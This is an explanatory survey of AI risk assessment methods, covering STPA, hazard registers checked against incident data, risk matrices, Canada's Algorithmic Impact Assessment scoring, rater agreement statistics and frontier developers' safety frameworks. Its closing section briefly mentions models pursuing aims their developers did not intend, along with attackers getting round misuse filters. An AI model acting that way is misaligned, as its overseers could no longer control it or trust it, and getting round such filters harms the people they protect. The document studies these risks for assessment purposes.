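System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method for finding harms that can occur even when no part has failed. Analysts examine how the people and machines in a system direct one another and what feedback each receives in return. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides the method into three steps.

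First, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what. For the retailer, the loss is refusing a qualified applicant without good reason. The personnel director sets the cut-off, the software applies it, and recruiters can reopen a refused application. Feedback comes from recruiters' decisions and shop managers' reports on new staff.

Second, the team looks at each control action (a decision or command by which one part of the system steers another) and asks when taking it, or not taking it, would be unsafe. For example, reopening an application is a control action, and not reopening one is unsafe when the application was wrongly refused.

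Third, the team asks how that could happen. Recruiters see only the applications that the software forwards, and their managers judge them on how fast they fill posts, so they have neither the information to spot mistaken refusals nor a reason to look for them. Suppose the retailer also retrains the model each year on recruiters' decisions. Applicants the model refused have no recruiter decision on file, so the new training data can't show that refusing them was a mistake. The error then persists through every update, even though the reader, the model and the recruiters all perform their roles as designed.

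A careful FMEA team could also find this if it treated the recruiters as a part, but the worksheet would not prompt the team to do so, because it has no place to record information about one part that never gets to another. STPA, in turn, does not deal with how likely a failure is, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains, so the team has to estimate likelihood separately. It also begins with an agreed list of losses. *From Silos to Systems* points out that engineers have mostly used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, whereas people disagree about which outcomes of an AI system count as harm. If the retailer's directors regard a preference for unbroken careers as good business, they won't list it as a loss, and the team won't analyse it.

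Evidence that structured methods such as STPA find more hazards comes mainly from outside AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites earlier work in which STPA found hazards that less structured methods had missed, but acknowledges that no technique can guarantee finding them all. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was about reliability and was made after the incidents, and it would be more convincing if the engineers had not known which incidents to look for.

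*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) said it was unclear whether anyone had used either method in AI practice. Researchers have since applied STPA to AI systems. These applications show that the method can identify hazards, but not how many it missed.

### Checking a list against what went wrong

To find out how many hazards a list missed, a researcher needs a record of actual harms, compiled by people who did not help write the list. In the retailer's case, several teams would each write and submit a register before launch. Reviewers would log the harms of the first year without seeing the registers. Other people would then match harms to entries without knowing which team or method had produced each entry.

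The main result would be the share of recorded harms that each register had anticipated, with more weight on the serious ones. The scoring would have to penalise long registers, because a team could copy out all 1,725 risks and miss very few harms without helping anyone. It would also need a rule for vague entries, since "unfair discrimination" would match almost any complaint about hiring.

The studies so far have used substitutes for such a record. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came closest in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and used a language model to extract the risks developers described. They compared these with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports of AI systems causing harm.

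Most developers had not tried to list any risks. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not added any risk information to the template. About 2% of all the cards described a risk.

Where developers did describe risks, they focused on bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and on technical failures and limits (37% compared with 24%). Every other category made up a smaller share of their mentions than of the incidents, and the gap was widest for malicious use.

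| Category | Developers' model cards | MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook harms that depend on what people do with a system. One developer listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which describes what a video model can do but doesn't identify harms such as deepfake scams.

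The finding about developers is fairly convincing. The finding about researchers is weaker, because 17% is not far below 22% and a language model labelled the incidents imperfectly. In a check on the repository's risks, its labels matched human ones 83% of the time and differed most often on malicious use and misinformation.

These figures also measure how much emphasis each risk gets, and a list can be complete even if its proportions are wrong. A developer who writes ten lines about bias and one good line about fraud has covered both. Rao and colleagues did not match any model's card to incidents involving that model, so they could not count the risks that developers had omitted. The database also depends on the press, which seldom hears about slow or private harms such as the retailer's wrongful refusals.

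A record limited to one group of people might be a fairer standard for checking assessors' lists of harms. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by type of harm and by what had failed. They conclude that tests of the model alone cannot predict the ways AI is most often reported to harm children. A researcher could describe the products involved to assessors who had not seen the incidents and count how many of the harms they foresaw.

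### Asking people and language models to foresee harm

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with software in place of the assessors. It takes a description of a use of AI and one risk from the MIT taxonomy, and turns them into a claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in CV screening". It then splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence on each, and accepts the original claim if the evidence supports more than half of them.

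For the test, the team used a language model to rewrite 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database as descriptions of systems that had not yet gone wrong. They also needed cases where a risk did not apply, which no database records, so they had ChatGPT invent 120, five for each subdomain.

LITMUS accepted 196 of the 200 real risks and 33 of the 120 invented ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real risks it accepted with the share of accepted risks that were real, was 0.91 out of 1. GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary language model, scored 0.92 on the same cases, and accepting every risk would have scored 0.77.

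LITMUS did better when the team reworded the claim to say that the risk did *not* apply. The ordinary model then raised 55 false alarms and LITMUS raised 11, although LITMUS also missed 23 real risks. LITMUS cited real sources, which would help an auditor who has to trace where a risk came from. Fewer than one in five of the ordinary model's citations were correct in every detail the team checked.

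But LITMUS was given the right answer each time, and recognising a risk that somebody has already named is much easier than thinking of it. A team could get round this by running all 24 subdomains for every system, but that would produce false alarms. If 20 subdomains didn't apply, the error rate on the invented cases would add five or six wrong entries to the register. The number would probably be higher in practice, because ChatGPT was told to invent unrelated scenarios and real borderline cases are harder. The web search also weakens the test, because it may have found coverage of the incidents themselves, which nobody assessing a system before launch would have.

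One of the risks LITMUS missed involved the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after its software mispriced houses. Given an anonymous description of that software, LITMUS found papers on how accurately models can predict house prices and rejected the risk. Tirupathi and colleagues say that a new hazard with little written about it will tend to fail their test, and that LITMUS does not produce a complete list of risks.

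Three experts also checked 50 of LITMUS's outputs. They judged whether each risk scenario made sense, whether the evidence was relevant, and whether LITMUS had correctly read the evidence as supporting or contradicting the claim. Pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time on average, and only 62% on the last question, without correcting for chance agreement. The majority view usually matched LITMUS's, but the experts were not asked whether LITMUS had missed any risks.

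In *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), participants did find gaps, though in the researchers' own scheme. The tool recommends past incidents that might be relevant to a new product, drawing on 2,034 of them. It originally compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. Twenty-one people familiar with AI tried it on a product of their choice, and their comments led the researchers to add 13 more features. These included vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, which the researchers had left out even though neither is an obscure consideration.

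The headline figures for RiskLens are less informative. A language model compared its recommendations with those of a generic alternative and preferred RiskLens 86.2% of the time, then 91.4% after the additions. The team had also rewritten the judging criteria to reflect participants' comments, so the rise doesn't show that the new features helped. The relevance ratings used to train the system came from a language model too. A sample check against human judgements helps, but agreement that an incident looks relevant doesn't establish that the new product will cause that harm.

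In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) wrote short scenarios in which an AI system used in hiring or medical diagnosis shows a particular bias, then asked people and a language model which harms could follow and for whom. One of their five biases is deployment bias, where a tool meant to assist people ends up deciding for them. The retailer's recruiters, for example, might treat the score as a final decision. The harms that participants named varied with the bias and the setting, which is a good reason not to reuse a list made for medical diagnosis in hiring. Tantalaki and colleagues call these links between biases and harms *perceived*. Their method could help a team think of harms early, when the design is still easy to change, but it measures only whether those harms are plausible.

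Any team that uses a language model to list risks should also check what the model leaves out. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) tried language models on the simpler task of copying safeguards out of documents. The models sometimes invented, merged or skipped items, and the team went back to doing the work by hand.

### From a list to measures and safeguards

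Once a hazard is on the list, the team needs some way to detect it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 computing papers and extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Almost half were measures of fairness. The model was the subject of 57% of the measures and its output the subject of 43%, with some counted under both. A quarter assessed how users interact with the output, and few covered interactions between the parts of a system.

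Much of the 25% consists of trust measures, which may record how users feel about a system rather than what happens to the people it affects. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. The retailer would therefore have plenty of ways to compare men's and women's scores, but much less help in measuring whether recruiters ever reconsider a rejected applicant. A team that lists only the risks it knows how to measure will fill its register with model faults. Rismani and colleagues also found that many measures came with no guidance on what value should cause concern.

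The lists of safeguards have a similar weakness. Saeri and colleagues collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents, mostly about the most capable general-purpose models, and sorted them into 23 types. The largest type was testing and auditing, with 127 entries. Four of the 13 documents did not link their mitigations to any risk, so a reader cannot tell what each measure is supposed to prevent.

The taxonomy also doesn't assess whether the mitigations work, what they cost or how they affect one another, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Thirteen documents can all recommend the same untested measure, so frequent mention doesn't show that a measure works. The retailer could find its monthly rereading of refusals in the taxonomy under "post-deployment monitoring", but it would still have to check whether rereading 200 CVs catches enough mistakes to be worth the recruiters' time.

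## Scoring likelihood and severity: whether assessors agree and what the scores mean

Once a hazard is in the register, the team must estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The retailer could get part of the answer by counting, because it had 1,000 old CVs to alter and run again. For many hazards there is nothing to count, so assessors pick a word or number from a scale and the tool converts their choices into a level of risk. Different assessors may pick different ratings for the same hazard, and the conversion can distort sensible estimates.

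### Multiplying likelihood by severity

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity. Its designer gives each cell a rating, such as low, medium or high, before anyone places a hazard in it. Many organisations number the rows and columns from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, so scores run from 1 to 25. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that people used matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to road building, but that little rigorous research had checked whether they improved decisions.

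Cox's own objections are mathematical. Suppose the retailer measures severity from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm it can imagine), divides each axis into five equal bins, and scores two invented hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update refuses every applicant for a month | 0.19 (bin 1) | 0.99 (bin 5) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.188 |
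| The software garbles two-column CVs | 0.41 (bin 3) | 0.21 (bin 2) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.086 |

Expected loss is likelihood times severity, or the average harm if the same situation arose many times. The faulty update has more than twice the expected loss of the garbled CVs but gets the lower score. The error comes from rounding, because the update's likelihood and severity both lie near the top of their bins, while those of the garbled CVs lie near the bottom.

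Using the midpoint of each bin instead of its number would still rank the update (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) below the garbled CVs (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). Dividing each axis into 20 bins would rank this pair correctly, but assessors would have to choose among 20 levels of likelihood with no more information than before.

Two hazards in the same cell can also have very different expected losses. In the bottom corner of the retailer's grid, a hazard with 0.02 on both axes gets the same score as one with 0.19 on both, although the second has about 90 times the expected loss. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%.

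Matrices do worst when the likely hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare. A simple grid with one cut at 0.5 on each axis rates a hazard low if both figures are below the cut, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, a hazard with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.09, while one with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low, with an expected loss of 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager would do better to set priorities at random than to follow the grid.

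This pattern is probably common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether it causes problems in practice. They used Canadian data on how often 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions occur, mostly among donors. These ranged from HIV, which was very rare and very severe, to mild viruses that a large share of donors carry. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81.

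The matrix did not misrank any of the real infections in this way, but it grouped very different risks together: calculated risks in the "low" category ranged from 0.003 to 3. Vatanpour and colleagues produced the error that Cox described only by adding hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these hazards medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the same curve gave a real virus in the low category a risk of 10. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

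That is mildly reassuring, but the frequencies in this test differed by a factor of about a million, which makes hazards easier to rank. The hazards of a single AI system may be much closer in frequency. The blood services also had records of how often each infection occurred, whereas an AI team often has to guess the likelihood as well as the severity.

Severity is also hard to rate when the outcome is uncertain. After a wrongful refusal, one applicant might lose a week's wages and another a home, so the rating depends on whether the assessor is rating the typical case or the worst case. Cox warned that differences like this can lead two users to give the same risk opposite ratings.

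### Adding up points in Canada

Canadian federal departments determine a level by adding points. The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 risk questions in six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
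| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways for people to challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise the risk score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

| Level | Meaning | Score |
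|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% |
| III | High impact | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% |

Some legal requirements, including those for peer review and human involvement in decisions, become stricter as the level rises. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must publish the final results.

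Under the 80% rule, a single mitigation point can change a system's impact level. A system with 90 risk points (53%) and 61 mitigation points is at Level III. One more mitigation point takes it past the 80% mark, which lowers its score to 76.5 points (45%) and moves it to Level II. Two teams that disagree about only one mitigation answer could therefore face different legal requirements.

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, where the department gets the least credit, but on risk questions it can understate the risk. A team that knows little about its vendor's software can therefore end up with a lower level than a team that has investigated it.

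It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The questionnaire has no separate estimate of likelihood, and its points come from questions as different as the reason for automating a service and the security classification of its data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat weights each question by how much risk the answer adds or removes, but its description of the tool does not report any test of those weights or whether two departments would reach the same level on the same system.

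The scoring has changed over time too. An earlier version of the tool from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the designers have repeatedly updated the criteria and the scoring algorithm since the requirement took effect in April 2019. Level II in one version may therefore not mean the same as Level II in another. A researcher comparing old and new assessments would have to rescore them all using the same version, and the old files may lack the information needed to answer the new questions.

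### How to measure agreement

Suppose two assessors separately rate the same 100 systems as low or high risk. Each calls 90 of them low, and they agree on 84.

| | Second assessor: low | Second assessor: high |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: low** | 82 | 8 |
| **First assessor: high** | 8 | 2 |

Agreement of 84% sounds good, but chance alone would produce about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides what is left by the most that the assessors could have added to it:

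kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa seems fair here, because each assessor rated ten systems high-risk and they agreed on only two of them. If a high rating triggers an outside review, changing the assessor would change eight of the ten systems reviewed.

Kappa also depends on which systems are in the sample. If each assessor had called 50 systems low and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.68. A low kappa can therefore mean either that assessors can't tell risky systems from safe ones or that the sample contained too few risky systems to test whether they can. A good study includes a mixture of risky and safe systems.

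On a scale with more than two levels, unweighted kappa penalises all disagreements equally, while weighted kappa penalises smaller ones less. On a four-level scale, a one-level disagreement receives a third of the full penalty with linear weights and a ninth with quadratic weights, so the same ratings can produce quite different kappa values.

Researchers use other statistics for other designs. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of assessors and with missing ratings. Gwet's AC2 uses a correction for chance that is less affected when most ratings fall in one category. For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between assessors or random error.

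In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers partly for their prominence and to illustrate particular failings, so the figure isn't a rate for the whole field. It was harder to judge whether the remaining papers had used a suitable statistic. Caban and three language models coded the papers separately, and their estimates of the share with a missing, incomplete or unsuitable statistic ranged from 61% to 84%.

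Cut-offs for good agreement are conventions. Many AI papers call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial". Caban traces that label to behavioural research and says it has no special authority for AI. Caban proposes minimum alphas of 0.70 for risk scoring and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system may launch or complies with a rule. These thresholds are also conventions, but it makes sense to require higher agreement when more depends on the score.

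### What happens when assessors rate the same thing

Four recent studies measured agreement on something resembling a risk score, but they did not rate the same kind of object.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) had people rate security threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, which proposes the computer-executable rules mentioned earlier, assessors rated controls in software projects. The other two studies rated single outputs. Tempest-Walters (2026) had a language model score medical treatment plans in *Toward AI epidemiology*, and Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists score chatbots' answers to people in distress in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*.

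| Study | Rated object | Assessors | Exact agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviv and colleagues | 25 threats | 8 people, of whom 4 or 8 rated each threat | 92% | Alpha 0.80, AC2 0.98 |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | 15 controls in each of 2 projects | 2 people | 60% | Kappa 0.41, or 0.73 with quadratic weights |
| Tempest-Walters | Risk level of 57 treatment plans | 1 language model, run twice | 88% | Weighted kappa 0.16 |
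| Jafari and colleagues | 360 chatbot answers | 3 psychiatrists | 33% between the most and least generous, over all eight scales | ICC 0.19 for severity of harm, 0.16 for likelihood |

None of the four had assessors work from the file on a whole system to an overall level, as a Canadian department does. Assessors who agree on individual threats could still disagree on the system, because one team might list a threat that another missed, or combine the same ratings differently. Chemical engineers have come closer by having separate teams assess the same plant.

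The best result came from breaking the judgement into small, defined questions. Aviv and colleagues used the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines a standard method for scoring software flaws with factors specific to AI agents. Participants rated 21 separate features of each threat, and the researchers calculated the score and severity band from their answers. Everyone rated the same five threats plus one of two batches of ten, which gave 120 threat ratings. In 111 of these, the severity band matched the one from the paper's original rater.

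The result is more impressive because the sample included threats near the boundary of the "High" band, where disagreement is most likely. But the participants had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire described each threat and specified the type of system it applied to. In an organisation, they would have had to find the threats and work out how the system was built.

The alpha of 0.80 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true figure could be well below Caban's minimum for risk scoring. Agreement looks much stronger when measured by AC2 (0.98), but this is probably because many of the threats fell into the same band.

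Narrow questions worked less well for the two assessors who rated controls. They scored 15 controls from 0 to 3 in frozen copies of each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, following a written guide that specified which files to inspect for each control. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were one level apart in 11 of the other 12. The published scores match for 11 controls in vLLM but only seven in KServe, so agreement on one project may not predict agreement on another. Two assessors and two projects are too few to show what is typical.

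Most of the disagreement arose where a project's documentation described a practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. For example, one assessor gave KServe's scanning for security flaws a 0 and the other gave it a 2. After discussion, they agreed to give unclear cases the lower score. This rule is cautious, and future assessors can apply it without having taken part in the discussion.

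The paper argues that such small differences are unlikely to have much effect on the final results. This may be too optimistic, because under the paper's main rule a safeguard can be no stronger than its weakest mandatory control. A one-level disagreement about that control can therefore change the safeguard's rating by one level.

Even a single assessor with fixed instructions, such as a language model, may not repeat its ratings. Tempest-Walters gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The model scored all 57 plans twice, on a setting meant to minimise random variation. Its risk levels matched 88% of the time, but it rated 52 of the 57 plans as high risk, so most of that agreement could have come from chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. Nearly all the cases were serious,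 so the test could hardly show whether the model can tell serious cases from minor ones, and the low kappa doesn't prove that it is bad at rating risk.

When the same model scored how well each plan followed medical guidelines, its raw agreement was slightly lower, at 84%, but its kappa was much higher, at 0.79, because those scores varied more. Comparing only the percentages would make the less reliable scale look more reliable.

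Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing. The model rated the quality of supporting evidence slightly higher in GPT-4's plans than in the specialists' (2.11 against 1.95 out of 3). The specialists gave shorter justifications and sometimes relied on evidence outside the guideline document the model was using. The model's scores may therefore partly reflect how fully a doctor writes up a decision.

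The psychiatrists had more training than most risk assessors but agreed least. Jafari and colleagues gave them a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute session to practise together. Each rated 360 answers from four AI models on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written them. The ICC for severity was 0.19, which means that only about a fifth of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the answers. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised the ICC to 0.41, which is still low.

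Like kappa, an ICC falls when the things being rated are similar. The psychiatrists' ratings were typically about half a point from their joint average, so the low figure may partly reflect answers that did not differ much. But similar answers can't explain the disagreement on the professional boundaries scale, which covered how clearly a chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

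According to the interviews, the scores differed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more generous one accepted an answer that didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. More practice might not have removed the difference, because both understood the scale but disagreed about what a chatbot should do. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgement. An organisation has to choose one of these standards before it scores anything, much as the retailer had to set its limit before it saw the results.

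Assessors disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. This is a problem because a safety assessment most needs agreement where the potential harm is greatest, though the pattern may be particular to psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues point out that psychiatrists often disagree about diagnoses even with a patient in front of them, and here they had only a few lines of text. There is less reason to expect such deep disagreement about whether a database is encrypted, for example.

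The psychiatrists' ratings of likelihood and severity also had a correlation of 0.91. They seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and based both ratings on it. If risk assessors do the same, multiplying the two ratings adds almost no information, and a matrix with separate axes for them looks more detailed than it is.

### Replacing judgement with observable facts

One response to this disagreement is to ask assessors for fewer opinions. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, are more concerned about a bias towards low ratings than about random differences, because a team that rates its own system as high-risk may have to delay the launch. They propose 64 factors that an organisation can document or check. For bias incidents, the team would record whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the use is new, how diverse the affected people are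 and how often such incidents have happened, instead of estimating their likelihood.

A rule of thumb converts the factors into ratings. Each rating starts at 1, and every factor that applies adds a point. If a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, three factors apply and the impact of a data leak is at least 4 out of 5. The team also rates its controls from 1 to 5 and calculates:

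risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

With likelihood and impact both at 4, a control rating of 3 gives a risk score of 6.4, a rating of 4 gives 3.2, and a rating of 5 gives zero. A team can therefore reduce the score for even the worst hazard to zero by giving its own controls the top rating. A rating of 1 still lowers the score by a fifth. Murphy and Matthews sort their factors under impact and likelihood, so the control rating still depends on expert judgement, and it is the number that a team in a hurry has most reason to inflate.

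Some factors are less objective than they look. Two assessors can disagree about whether data are "very sensitive", and a company that never looks for bias incidents will have none on record. The two assessors of KServe and vLLM had similar difficulty, although they were looking at files. An item such as "has the team tested for bias?" needs a rule about what counts as proof, or one assessor will accept a policy that promises tests while another asks for the results.

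Outsiders can later check a rating based on written evidence more easily than one based on a hunch. But written evidence doesn't establish that the factors predict harm, or that each deserves exactly one point. Murphy and Matthews say organisations still need to try the framework in varied settings to see whether it improves decisions or reduces incidents. Test results could replace some of the remaining judgement, although capability evaluations have their own problems.

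### Adding unlike risks

A director may want one figure for the whole system. The retailer's register contains wrongful refusals and cheating by applicants, and might also contain leaks of personal data. To combine them, somebody has to decide how many leaked addresses are as bad as one wrongful refusal. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on assessment techniques, which says that users of a matrix can't define how many low risks equal a medium one. Organisations often still need an overall result, and the rule they choose for combining scores can determine it. Here are two invented designs for the screening system, with each risk scored from 1 to 5.

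| Design | Wrongful refusals | Data leaks | Cheating | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Design A is safer if the scores are averaged, but design B is safer if only the highest score counts. Averaging lets good data security offset wrongful refusals, even though that security does little to help the applicants who are refused. Using the highest score prevents this, but most improvements then leave the result unchanged. If the retailer cut design B's data risk from 3 to 1, its highest score would still be 3.

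Canada's questionnaire adds the scores for its areas together, so a high score in one area can also offset a low score in another. A system with every available point for impact and for the type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 of 169 points (36%), which is Level II, "moderate impact". A system with the maximum in the other four areas and no points for impact or type of decision would score 109 points (64%), which is Level III, "high impact". Real systems will not score so unevenly, but much of a score labelled "impact" can come from other areas.

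A total score can also fall while the worst risk stays the same. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* rates the feasibility of each of 54 attack techniques against a project from 0 to 3, then multiplies that rating by an impact score, which the researchers fixed at 2 for every technique. They recalculated the results for five projects as if each had strengthened the same group of controls. The totals fell by 7% to 18%, but in all five projects at least one attack kept the maximum score of 6. Someone who saw only the totals might think the projects had dealt with their most serious weaknesses.

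The researchers then changed the rule for combining controls but kept the control scores the same. When a safeguard was only as strong as its weakest control, all five projects got the maximum total of 324, both before and after the improvements. When the strongest control was enough, KServe's total before the improvements was 192. Two assessors could therefore agree on every control in KServe and still report anything from a moderate 192 to the maximum, depending on their organisation's policy for combining controls.

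Even a good total score wouldn't be enough to decide how to spend a safety budget. Cox argued that risk categories aren't enough either, because a manager also needs to know what each measure costs and how much risk it removes. A cheap fix for a medium risk may prevent more harm than an expensive one that barely reduces a high risk.

The retailer rejects the system if any one risk is unacceptable, so it doesn't have to decide how many refusals are as bad as one leak. Its director has no single average to compare with other projects, but can see in the register which hazard is holding up the launch.

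## Turning model tests into risk estimates

The retailer tested its screening system on the same job the system would do after launch. Developers of frontier AI run far more tests, but their tests resemble real use less closely. For example, they give a new model hacking puzzles and try to work out from its score what criminals could do with it. They can't give the model to criminals and count the ransomware attacks.

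### From a score to a decision

Most frontier developers rely on capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards when a model scores high enough on a capability evaluation. The table applies this reasoning to a hypothetical model.

| Step | What the developer knows | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model solves 60% of the puzzles | Real targets resemble the puzzles |
| Threshold | The score is above the line | Harm becomes unacceptable at about that line |
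| Safeguards | A filter stops most harmful requests in trials | Attackers won't get round the filter, and it is always running |
| Decision | Staff rate the remaining risk "low" | Other people would accept the same risk |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which the solver attacks specially prepared software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of them, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60%. These scores alone can't tell us how many more attacks criminals would carry out with the newer model. The increase could be close to zero if criminals are limited by their ability to launder the money, or far more than threefold if the newer model can do the one step that used to stop them.

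*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in practice, because the scores are inflated or the test differs too much from real use. Tests also become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research have "saturated", meaning that the models now solve nearly everything in them. A saturated test shows that a model can do the hardest task on the list, but not how much more it can do.

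Ziosi and colleagues raised the problem that readers can't tell from the threshold how much harm the company has decided to accept. Relying on the threshold also means the company never measures the risk itself, so it can't say how far a safeguard reduces that risk. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss combinations. A company might tolerate one model that writes convincing emails and another that writes malicious software, but a model that does both could run most of an attack.

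Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. The same blog post describes Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The company had already rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for part of that period and later had to revise the rating.

The final decision often depends on how people interpret verbal estimates of probability. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that an unknown, severe and pervasive form is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes those phrases to mean 1% and 60% gets a 0.4% chance of unmitigated catastrophic harm. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10% and keeps the 60% gets a chance ten times as high, 4%.

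### What the developers promise in writing

Developers set out their thresholds and safeguards in published policies called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by staff at the research organisation SaferAI, grades the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The graders calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

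| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A company could greatly improve its governance score by copying its competitors, but it would gain much less in risk analysis, where the best commitments combined score only 39%. This fits the view that developers don't yet have good methods for turning tests into risk estimates, although it could also mean that the graders expected more than anyone can deliver.

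No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. The graders also found many phrases such as "may consider" in descriptions of important actions like pausing development. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

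The graders assessed the companies' documents, not their practices, and list this among the study's limitations. They also mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use their own judgement in scoring. Their criteria follow a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped propose. That gives the scores a clear basis, but a company that manages risk well in some other way would lose marks. Testing whether a high grade means less harm would require comparing the grades with what the companies' models later did.

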